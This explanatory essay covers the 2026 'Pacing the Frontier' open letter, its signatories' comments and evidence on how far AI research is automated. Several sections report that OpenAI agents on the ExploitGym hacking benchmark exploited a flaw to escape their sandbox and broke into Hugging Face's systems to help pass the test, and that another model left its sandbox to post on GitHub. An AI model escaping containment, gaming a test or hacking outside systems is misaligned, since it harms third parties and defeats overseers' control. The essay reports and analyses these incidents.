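# Automated AI Research and the OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack as Reasons for the Pacing the Frontier Letter

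## The letter, the hack and the order of events

*Pacing the Frontier* is an open letter to the United States government that employees of leading artificial intelligence companies published on 28 July 2026. On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their stated reason is that AI may soon do the work of AI researchers, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

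A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The letter does not mention the hack, but most news reports covered the two together.

### The request

The statement is seven sentences long, and much of its meaning depends on a few terms. A frontier AI company develops the most capable current models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. Automated AI research means AI systems doing what AI researchers do (choosing experiments, running and interpreting them, building new models) with little or no human labour. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better systems, which then help to build the next ones.

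Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI develops, and slowing it when needed, whereas a pause is a halt to some or all AI development or training. The signatories ask only that somebody develop the means of pacing, which a government could hold for years without using. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, published in Fortune, that they do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

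Some of the coverage missed this distinction. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, makes the error in its headline and in its first sentence, which says staff are urging the government to slow the pace of development. The second sentence gives the actual request. The distinction probably explains some of the letter's reach. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people who favoured getting ready could sign even if they thought it was too early to act.

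The signatories do not describe the tools. They write that the world lacks them today, and that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Going by Nolan's account, the tools may include neutral, government-backed guidance, with some way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

The request also opens by mentioning "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". The Trump administration had been intervening in releases for two months. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. International limits were harder to ask of the same administration, which had argued that global AI governance would put the United States at a disadvantage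 against China, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### Who signed and who organised it

The best-known signatory is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Four of his co-founders also signed: Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, signed too. So did Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Anca Dragan, Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, who is listed first, co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller company.

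The count kept rising for days, so reports of the letter give different numbers. It was 1,134 on 28 July and had reached 1,224 by the time Mowshowitz wrote about the letter the next day. It was 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and 1,324 on 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The fullest breakdown of signatories is from the first day. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a plain-text copy of the site's list of signatories and comments, which had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, made a slightly later count that evening and divided each company's total by its headcount on LinkedIn. The table compares the two counts.

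| Employer | Signatories, 28 July | Share of the list | Trask's estimate of the share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| All others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

Trask's percentages are rough. For Google he used a headcount of 10,219, which must be DeepMind's alone, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. DeepMind's own share must therefore be lower than 1.9%. The signatories also include people who aren't researchers, among them a recruiter, a network engineer and several people in sales. On Trask's figures, about 4% of the staff of the three companies had signed by the first evening. That is a small minority, though some of the others may not have seen the letter yet. The list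 is significant mainly because a far larger share of the senior scientists signed. Mowshowitz noticed a conspicuous lack of signatures from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, "helped organize" the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Notebookcheck credits the same two groups with organising it outright. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on Capitol Hill on 29 July that his company had helped to shape the letter's language, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The letter was therefore not a revolt of staff against management, at least at OpenAI and at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed it.

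Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter officially, in statements that Mowshowitz reprints. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition and that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. OpenAI was more conditional, writing that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work that the US government would lead. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond.

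Meta's position was the most awkward. On the day its chief scientist signed the letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". The 62 signatures from Meta employees are therefore very little evidence of the company's own view.

### The hack in brief

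An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps using tools. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate a model being tested from other systems and the internet.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents in a sandbox on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. From 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in software inside the test environment to reach the public internet. They looked for material that would help them solve the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service.

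### From June to July 2026

The public story begins earlier, on 4 June, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, and Jack Clark, the co-founder who later signed the letter. They reported that, as of May, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase. They warned that AI might in time design its own successors, though they said this was not yet happening and was not inevitable. Quartz (2026) reported that they wanted AI developers and governments to have a shared mechanism for slowing frontier development or pausing it temporarily. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* stresses the condition that companies be able to verify one another's restraint. According to Axios, no frontier company had explicitly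 called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism before.

Much of the letter's argument was in print about five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's publication had already linked the automation of AI research to the risk of losing control and proposed a coordinated brake. Between that publication and the letter, the wording changed from "pause" to "pace".

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had found and stopped an intrusion earlier that week. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from end to end, and that it had used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the attacker's agents. It supposed that someone had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model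 without restrictions. It reported the attack to law enforcement. For five days the public knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack and had good reason to assume that a human criminal was behind it.

OpenAI was slow to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own systems. According to its later technical report, it detected suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, and on 20 July it concluded that this was probably related to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face. It disclosed the episode publicly on 21 July, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and attributing it to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* noted that on 20 July OpenAI had described a separate case, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

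The letter followed on Tuesday 28 July. OpenAI added details to its account of the hack the same day, including the name of the software through which its agents had escaped and the fact that it had deactivated the research model. In a podcast interview that CNN also dates to that Tuesday, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself against the new capabilities. A reporter covering the letter that evening would therefore have had both the update on the hack and Altman's remark about pacing in the same day's news.

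The demand grew stronger after the summer. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that by mid-September Amodei had published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and that major developers backed it. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. Those commitments went beyond the July letter, and readers who learn of the letter through the September news can easily mistake it for a call to slow down.

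### The question this leaves

The signatories gave the automation of AI research as the reason for their request. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skill, not doing AI research, and they went outside the test to pass it. Yet CNN presented the hack as part of the letter's background, and Nolan placed the letter "in the wake of a security breach that has rattled the AI industry".

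There may be good reasons to link the hack to automated AI research. A company that cannot keep its models inside a sandbox is harder to trust with models that build other models, and a person could believe this even if the letter does not mention it. The hack may also have made the letter more persuasive than its argument justified, simply because it was recent and alarming. Which explanation is closer to the truth depends on how close AI companies are to automating their research, what went wrong at OpenAI, and whether that kind of failure is evidence about the danger of automated research.

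## The letter's argument and the reasons signatories wrote down

Seventy of the people who signed the letter on the first day also posted a comment on its website. The letter's argument starts from automated AI research, but at most 13 of these comments mention it, and one mentions the Hugging Face hack.

### The argument in five premises

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* use few connecting words, so a reader has to supply some of the logic. The argument seems to be this:

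1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Nobody can say exactly how much this would speed up AI progress, but there is "a real risk" that capabilities would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the new systems.
3. Industry, government and society may therefore need the option to buy time, so that they can deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.
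4. Every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.
5. The world does not yet have the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier.

From these premises the signatories conclude that the US government should support an international effort to develop the missing tools.

They hedge the first three premises and state the last two flatly. The first contains two hedges, because it says only that companies *believe* they *could* be close. Taken literally, it would be true even if the companies were quite wrong about their own research, so the argument also depends on the companies being in a good position to know. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* at least gives a date for the company's belief, saying that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff by March 2028.

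The signatories give no probability or date in the second premise. The word "or" also makes it easier to satisfy, since progress that left people in control of systems they did not understand would be enough. The third premise is weaker still, because someone who puts the chance of ever needing a slowdown at one in twenty can agree that society "may need the option" of one. The signatories state the fourth without a hedge, but they describe only pressure and do not claim that nobody can slow down alone.

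The letter's argument is so hedged that it works like an argument for insurance. If a slowdown might become necessary, and nobody could carry one out today, then it makes sense to prepare. But this depends on two assumptions that the signatories leave out. The first is that the tools take so long to build that anyone who waited for clear evidence of danger would get them too late. The second is that building them does not do too much harm, for instance by giving a government a means of controlling AI that it then abuses. Several commenters argue for the first assumption, and several worry about the second.

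Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be lethal, wrote the harshest close reading of the letter. Mowshowitz reprinted the critique with replies. Soares approved of the sentences about automating AI research ("Solid!") but thought the statement as a whole was "softpedaling". He objected, among other things, to the phrase "address emerging risks" in the third premise. He suspected that the public would take it to mean present-day trouble, such as models that break out of secure enclosures and hack other companies, while the signatories would mean the danger that self-improving AI might replace humanity. He would have preferred them to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing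 that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

If Soares is right about this, the hack could be a reason to sign the letter even though the letter does not mention it. The first two premises concern automated research, but the third refers to risks, security and oversight in general, so someone worried mainly about a failed sandbox could sign because of that premise alone.

The last phrase of the request is also unclear. "The frontier of automated AI development" might mean the use of AI to do AI research, or advanced AI development in general, now that AI does so much of the work. Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, signed but noted that "much more clarity will be needed" about it. The difference matters because the signatories want to build on existing work to monitor model releases, while a company would automate its research internally, before it released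 anything. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI similarly warned in his comment that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, and so "slow access without slowing the frontier".

### What the 70 comments mention

The plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from 28 July contains all the comments up to that evening. In the table below, a comment counts towards a reason if its writer mentions that reason, even in passing or to question it. One comment can count towards several reasons, so the numbers add up to more than 70.

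| Reason | What counts as mentioning it | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race, competition or rivals' incentives, or the claim that nobody can slow down alone | 20 |
| Speed | AI is advancing fast now, or faster than people expected or can handle | 17 |
| Having the option | A means of slowing down should exist in case the world needs it | 16 |
| Automated AI research | AI doing or speeding up AI research, or improving itself | 13 |
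| Control | Keeping or losing human control of AI, or AI whose aims or behaviour people cannot trust | 13 |
| Cyber or biological misuse | Cyberattacks or biological weapons | 5 |
| The Hugging Face hack | The incident itself | 1 |

The count of 13 comments about automated research is generous, because only 11 clearly refer to AI doing AI research or improving itself. Leo Gao, Jason Wolfe and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote three of these, and Alex Cloud, Nicholas Joseph, Alanna Slocum and an anonymous colleague at Anthropic wrote four. The other four are by Dawn Song and Prakash Murugesan of Meta, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, and Edward Hughes of Inherent, a smaller company. The remaining two comments, by Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, discuss faster AI research and development without saying that AI would be doing it.

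Some of the other counts depend more on how strictly the comments are classified. Many comments imply that AI is moving fast without saying so, and a looser rule would raise the count for speed above 20. The count for competition would rise to 22 if it included Hadfield and Jeff Klingner of Google, who discuss the difficulty of coordination but do not mention a race.

Twenty-five comments mention none of these reasons. Some are slogans. Teddy Lee of Anthropic, for example, wrote only that seat belts and speed limits save lives. Others make different points. Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, offers the international treaty on the ozone hole as a model. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now, and her reasons include labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment.

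Competition is the most common reason signatories gave, but it is little help in determining whether automated research or the hack worried them more. It explains why companies would need help to slow down, but not why anyone would want them to. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, writes that competition forces companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. His colleague Swante Scholz worries that Google is contributing to the race. Both would presumably say the same whatever catastrophe they had in mind.

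Commenters disagree about competition between countries. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily, and that an arms race with China is the much larger threat. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supports the letter but wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, writes that China has shown a desire to collaborate on safety and that the United States should take up the offer.

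Most of the signatories who comment on speed were surprised by the recent pace. Matthew Rahtz of Google has evaluated AI capabilities for three years and was still shocked by it. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, has worked in AI for a decade, and progress keeps outpacing her predictions. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, writes that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent some new risk, and that they will eventually meet a problem that needs more time. None of these comments depends on AI doing the research, so a reader could accept all three and still reject the letter's second premise.

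Hadfield does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but he thinks faster AI research over the next couple of years could make it so, and he wants the option of slowing down to exist by then. His comment is perhaps the closest of any to the letter's argument.

At least four commenters want more than the letter asks for. Gao writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Klingner thinks coordination will become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies all know that the others also see the need to slow down. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, sees nothing to lose from a collective slowdown. Some commenters clearly want a slowdown, then, though Wildeford may well be right that the signatories he talked to did not want a pause.

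### Models doing research work

Two of the comments that mention automated research are first-hand accounts of it. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. He writes that the models do more of the work every month, including building infrastructure, optimising code, and designing and analysing experiments. He says this has "drastically altered how we work" and significantly sped up his team's progress. He is not sure whether or where the trend will level off. He thinks it is prudent to be able to slow down deliberately, because a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society.

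Alex Cloud, also on Anthropic's technical staff, describes writing code by hand a year earlier and using Claude to suggest additions and answer questions. Cloud now writes no code and gives high-level instructions to Claude, which runs experiments to test ideas at a pace Cloud could never have managed alone. Cloud expects the trend to continue, possibly until AI development is dramatically faster and needs almost no human input, and does not think the world is ready for that.

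These accounts are stronger evidence than most of the comments because each writer is describing their own job. Both writers say that models have taken over the implementation of research, and Joseph says they have also taken over part of experiment design. Cloud still gives the instructions, which suggests that a person still chooses what to investigate. Neither writer quantifies the speed-up, and both work for the company that had published a warning about this trend in June. Their accounts are good evidence that Anthropic has automated a large part of its research work, but much weaker evidence for the second premise, since both writers are guessing about what happens next.

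The others who mention automated research disagree about how soon it will matter. Murugesan, a research engineer at Meta, writes that the risks of recursive self-improvement "are here now". Song writes that many researchers think it is plausible within the next few years. Wolfe writes that many experts think an intelligence explosion, in which self-improvement keeps speeding up, is plausible within two years. The anonymous Anthropic employee writes that people inside the companies are debating whether AI will advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four", while many politicians still suspect that the capabilities are marketing.

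Gao illustrates the second premise with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others and, past a critical point, the process sustains itself. Gao thinks AI's ability to create better AI has a similar critical point. Schulman is much more measured. He signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that automated AI research may call for coordination, so that each company knows the others know it too. He would also like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

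Five of the 22 commenters from Anthropic mention automated research, as do four of the 15 from OpenAI and none of the 16 from Google. The numbers are too small to prove much, but Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that officially endorsed the letter, are also where staff most often repeat its main reason.

### The case for having the option, and the doubts

Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, wrote one of the longest comments and the most careful defence of the request. She argues that AI agents can now find and exploit real software vulnerabilities, which could enable large-scale cyberattacks if safeguards are lacking, and that recursive self-improvement might soon take AI beyond people's ability to understand and govern it. She also concedes that pacing is "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure", that the world may never need it, and that a badly designed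 version could do more harm than good.

She treats these concessions as a reason to start early. Because pacing is so hard to design well, she writes, nobody can safely invent it during a crisis, so researchers must build and test it beforehand. She says the system must be international, because no single company or country can pace a frontier that everyone else is racing towards. It must also rest on rigorous, verifiable measurements of risk, because an arbitrary threshold could stifle innovation and still miss the real danger. She distinguishes building the capacity from deciding to use it, which she thinks would need great caution and broad international consensus.

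Song thus states the assumption about timing that the letter leaves out. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, reaches the same conclusion despite believing that any attempt to pace AI will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. If somebody is going to attempt it anyway, Sawyer would rather they plan it methodically than improvise in reaction to a crisis. This view is compatible with hoping that nobody ever uses the tools. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines also thinks that a crisis would produce a bad mechanism, and he particularly fears that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands.

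Joshua Achiam supports the letter's request but questions the reason it gives. He is not sure that automated AI research is "the right or only thing" for the government to prepare to pace, and he does not know what form the tools should take. He thinks pacing may already be justified because many frontier capabilities have both peaceful and harmful uses, but he hopes the tools will not be expansive or excessive. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his own endorsement "conflicted". He firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules that govern them to their own advantage, and he is wary of what any government might do with technology this powerful. He signed because he also thinks governments need to understand what is coming.

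Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic left only a link to his March essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which covers both of the letter's unstated assumptions at length. Carlsmith thinks there is quite a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning gaining the ability to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. His basic reason is that safety research takes time, even when AI systems do most of it.

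Carlsmith finds the international version much harder to defend. Agreements between countries tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development, and they may give authoritarian governments an advantage. A clumsy attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He allows that these drawbacks could outweigh the benefits of every available form of restraint, even if AI still posed a serious risk. He is more hopeful about the fourth premise than many of the commenters. He argues that a country might prefer to go slowly if it expected its rival to do the same, because rushing could destroy both.

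### The one comment about the hack

Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, is the only commenter who mentions the Hugging Face hack. Smith opens by agreeing with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that humanity is in the foothills of the singularity. Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity* reports that Hassabis closed Google's developer conference with the phrase. Smith then calls the breakout from OpenAI "a clear and undeniable warning sign" that people are not yet prepared to handle AI systems more capable than the cleverest humans. Smith concludes that researchers need time to work on alignment and control, and that the race cannot be allowed to go on.

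This argument does not use the letter's first two premises. Smith cites a failure of control at OpenAI as a reason for needing more time, but does not say that AI is about to take over AI research. The word "singularity" often implies self-improving AI, so a generous reader might see a hint of that claim. But the argument would be no stronger or weaker if automated research were decades away.

The Decoder pointed out that one of the two benchmarks Song cites is ExploitGym, the test behind the hack. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. Song uses the results to show what an attacker could do with such agents. The Hugging Face hack had no human attacker, and she does not discuss the possibility of agents breaking into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

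The other comments on cyberattacks are also about misuse or general risk. An anonymous Meta employee thinks people have exaggerated the advanced security abilities of frontier models, but worries that attackers could use ordinary models to target hospitals and schools around the clock, because they would no longer be short of human labour.

### How far the comments represent the signatories

The 70 commenters were self-selected and made up about 6% of those who had signed. Meta's staff were over-represented, as they made up 5% of the signatories but wrote 20% of the comments, while Anthropic's staff made up 47% and wrote 31%. Most of the famous signatories did not comment. Of the first ten people on the list, only Schulman and Shengjia Zhao did. Comments kept coming in, and there were 76 by the time the letter had 1,171 signatories.

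Few commenters mention the hack, and the reason is especially hard to determine. None of the 15 commenters from OpenAI mentions it. They include Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for misalignment (AI systems pursuing something other than what their developers intended), though he warns that new models are making misalignment more consequential every couple of weeks. OpenAI's staff may have thought it unwise to discuss an incident their employer was still explaining to the public, even though the site describes all comments as personal. People at other companies may have felt it was unkind to mention a rival's accident, or risky because their own company might have the next one.

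Signing anonymously could have made commenting less awkward, but only 5 of the 267 anonymous signatories (about 2%) left a comment, compared with 7.5% of those who gave their names. None of the five comments mentions the hack.

The letter itself must also have influenced what people wrote. Some signatories may have repeated its wording about automated AI research without having thought much about the subject, while others may have left the subject out because the letter already covered it. The 57 commenters who do not mention automated research may therefore still have been moved by it. The comments are evidence against the claim that the hack was the reason most signatories would give in public, but they cannot rule out that it made many people more willing to sign. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed in an interview with Nolan that many signatories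 had "a general sense of uneasiness" with many causes.

People can sign an open letter for reasons very different from those it gives, as an earlier letter shows. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told them that he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample was small and, like the 2026 commenters, self-selected.

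The 2026 letter is much shorter and asks for less, so signatories probably had less to disagree with. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, signed it but left no comment on the site. Two days later, he gave his reason in a blog post, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026): "I agree with the statement." Other signatories may have had the same reason and seen no need to write it down.

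## Automated AI research: what it means and how close the companies were

Whether the companies had good reason to believe they could be close to automating AI research depends on how much of a researcher's job AI must do for the research to count as automated. By July 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, but people still chose what the company investigated.

### Four stages of automation

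AI research consists of several kinds of work, and AI has taken them over at very different speeds.

| Stage | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding to order | Writes and repairs code that somebody has asked for | Plan the research, design the experiments, interpret the results |
| Well-defined research tasks | Takes a stated goal and runs experiments until it reaches it | Choose the goal and decide how to measure success |
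| Choosing and judging research | Proposes questions, picks the experiments worth running, decides which results to trust | Supervise and correct |
| Full automation | Does the whole job, including building its own successor | Nothing on which the research depends |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an "automated AI researcher", which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI wants even this system to work under human supervision, so the company could reach both goals without fully automating AI research.

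A high share of AI-written code is very weak evidence about the later stages. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model learns better when the hardest training examples come last, and asks an agent to write the training code, run it and plot the results. The plot shows an improvement, but the researcher notices that the new model also trained for longer than the old one, distrusts the result and drops the idea. AI wrote 100% of the code, and the researcher made every decision that mattered. The share would still be 100% if the agent had thought of the question and spotted the flaw itself.

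Coding is also only part of research, so speeding it up has a limited effect. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's week and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60% takes as long as before, so the researcher works at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude began producing much more code and human review became the bottleneck.

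### What was public on 28 July

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provided the most detailed public evidence at the time of the letter. Most news reports repeated its figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code. That share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

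If output per engineer is eight times what it was in 2024, and up to a fifth of it is not Claude's, then the code not written by Claude could be as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged that year. Some of that code is automatically generated, so this doesn't show that engineers are typing more than they used to. But an 80% share is compatible with Claude mostly adding code that nobody would otherwise have written.

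In March, Anthropic also asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's evidence on well-defined research tasks is much stronger. It tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of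 real training, but the results can still be used to compare models with each other and with a skilled person.

In a more ambitious experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a modest computing cost of about $18,000. The comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage because they had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized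 models.

Anthropic's attempt to measure research judgement produced the least impressive numbers. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had chosen poorly and taken a detour, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

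Anthropic concluded that "large performance gaps persist" in choosing goals, but gave two reasons why this might not hold automation back for long. The first is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This suggests that research will get faster, but gives little support to the idea that people will become unnecessary. The second reason, which was a guess at the time, is that judgement may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

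In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026, and it was working towards an automated researcher by March 2028. The letter appeared about a month before the first deadline. The best-known remark from Google DeepMind, Hassabis's about the foothills of the singularity, was an expectation, not a measurement of progress.

The main outside evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, however fast the model is. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, and then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. In the usual form of the curve, the probability of success on a task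 of human length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

Anthropic's summary of these measurements puts the horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. Even people who followed the numbers professionally did not expect this. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Cotra thought this was far too low, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explains. However, METR had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

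A model can have a long horizon on software tasks and still be poor at other parts of research. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three of its measures, but all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but it is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good question.

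### OpenAI's account of its own research

On 6 September, less than six weeks after the letter, OpenAI said it had met the goal of an automated research intern. It published a lot of data with the announcement, and the most widely repeated figure was that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

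An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, whether or not the agent achieved anything. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea therefore adds at least one workday to the total. Kahn described the figure as "more than three days of research output" for each human day, which is a much bigger claim than OpenAI made.

OpenAI's other activity figures have similar weaknesses. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had far more computing power.

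The data on delegated tasks are more useful. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. Every type had grown since January, particularly technical help and monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

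OpenAI probably did meet its goal as it had defined it, although this evidence seems inconsistent with an intern that can do several days' work. The definition requires only that the system work "under human direction", and somebody who steps in to correct an agent is directing it, so an intern that needs frequent supervision could still qualify. The success figures also stop in July, before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model.

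A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, added figures for tasks that agents finished without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The stages of automation therefore do not follow one another neatly, since OpenAI's agents can supervise parts of an experiment but still fail at difficult programming, even though programming was the first thing AI companies automated.

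### Benchmarks and real work

Two days later METR published a major update to its time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

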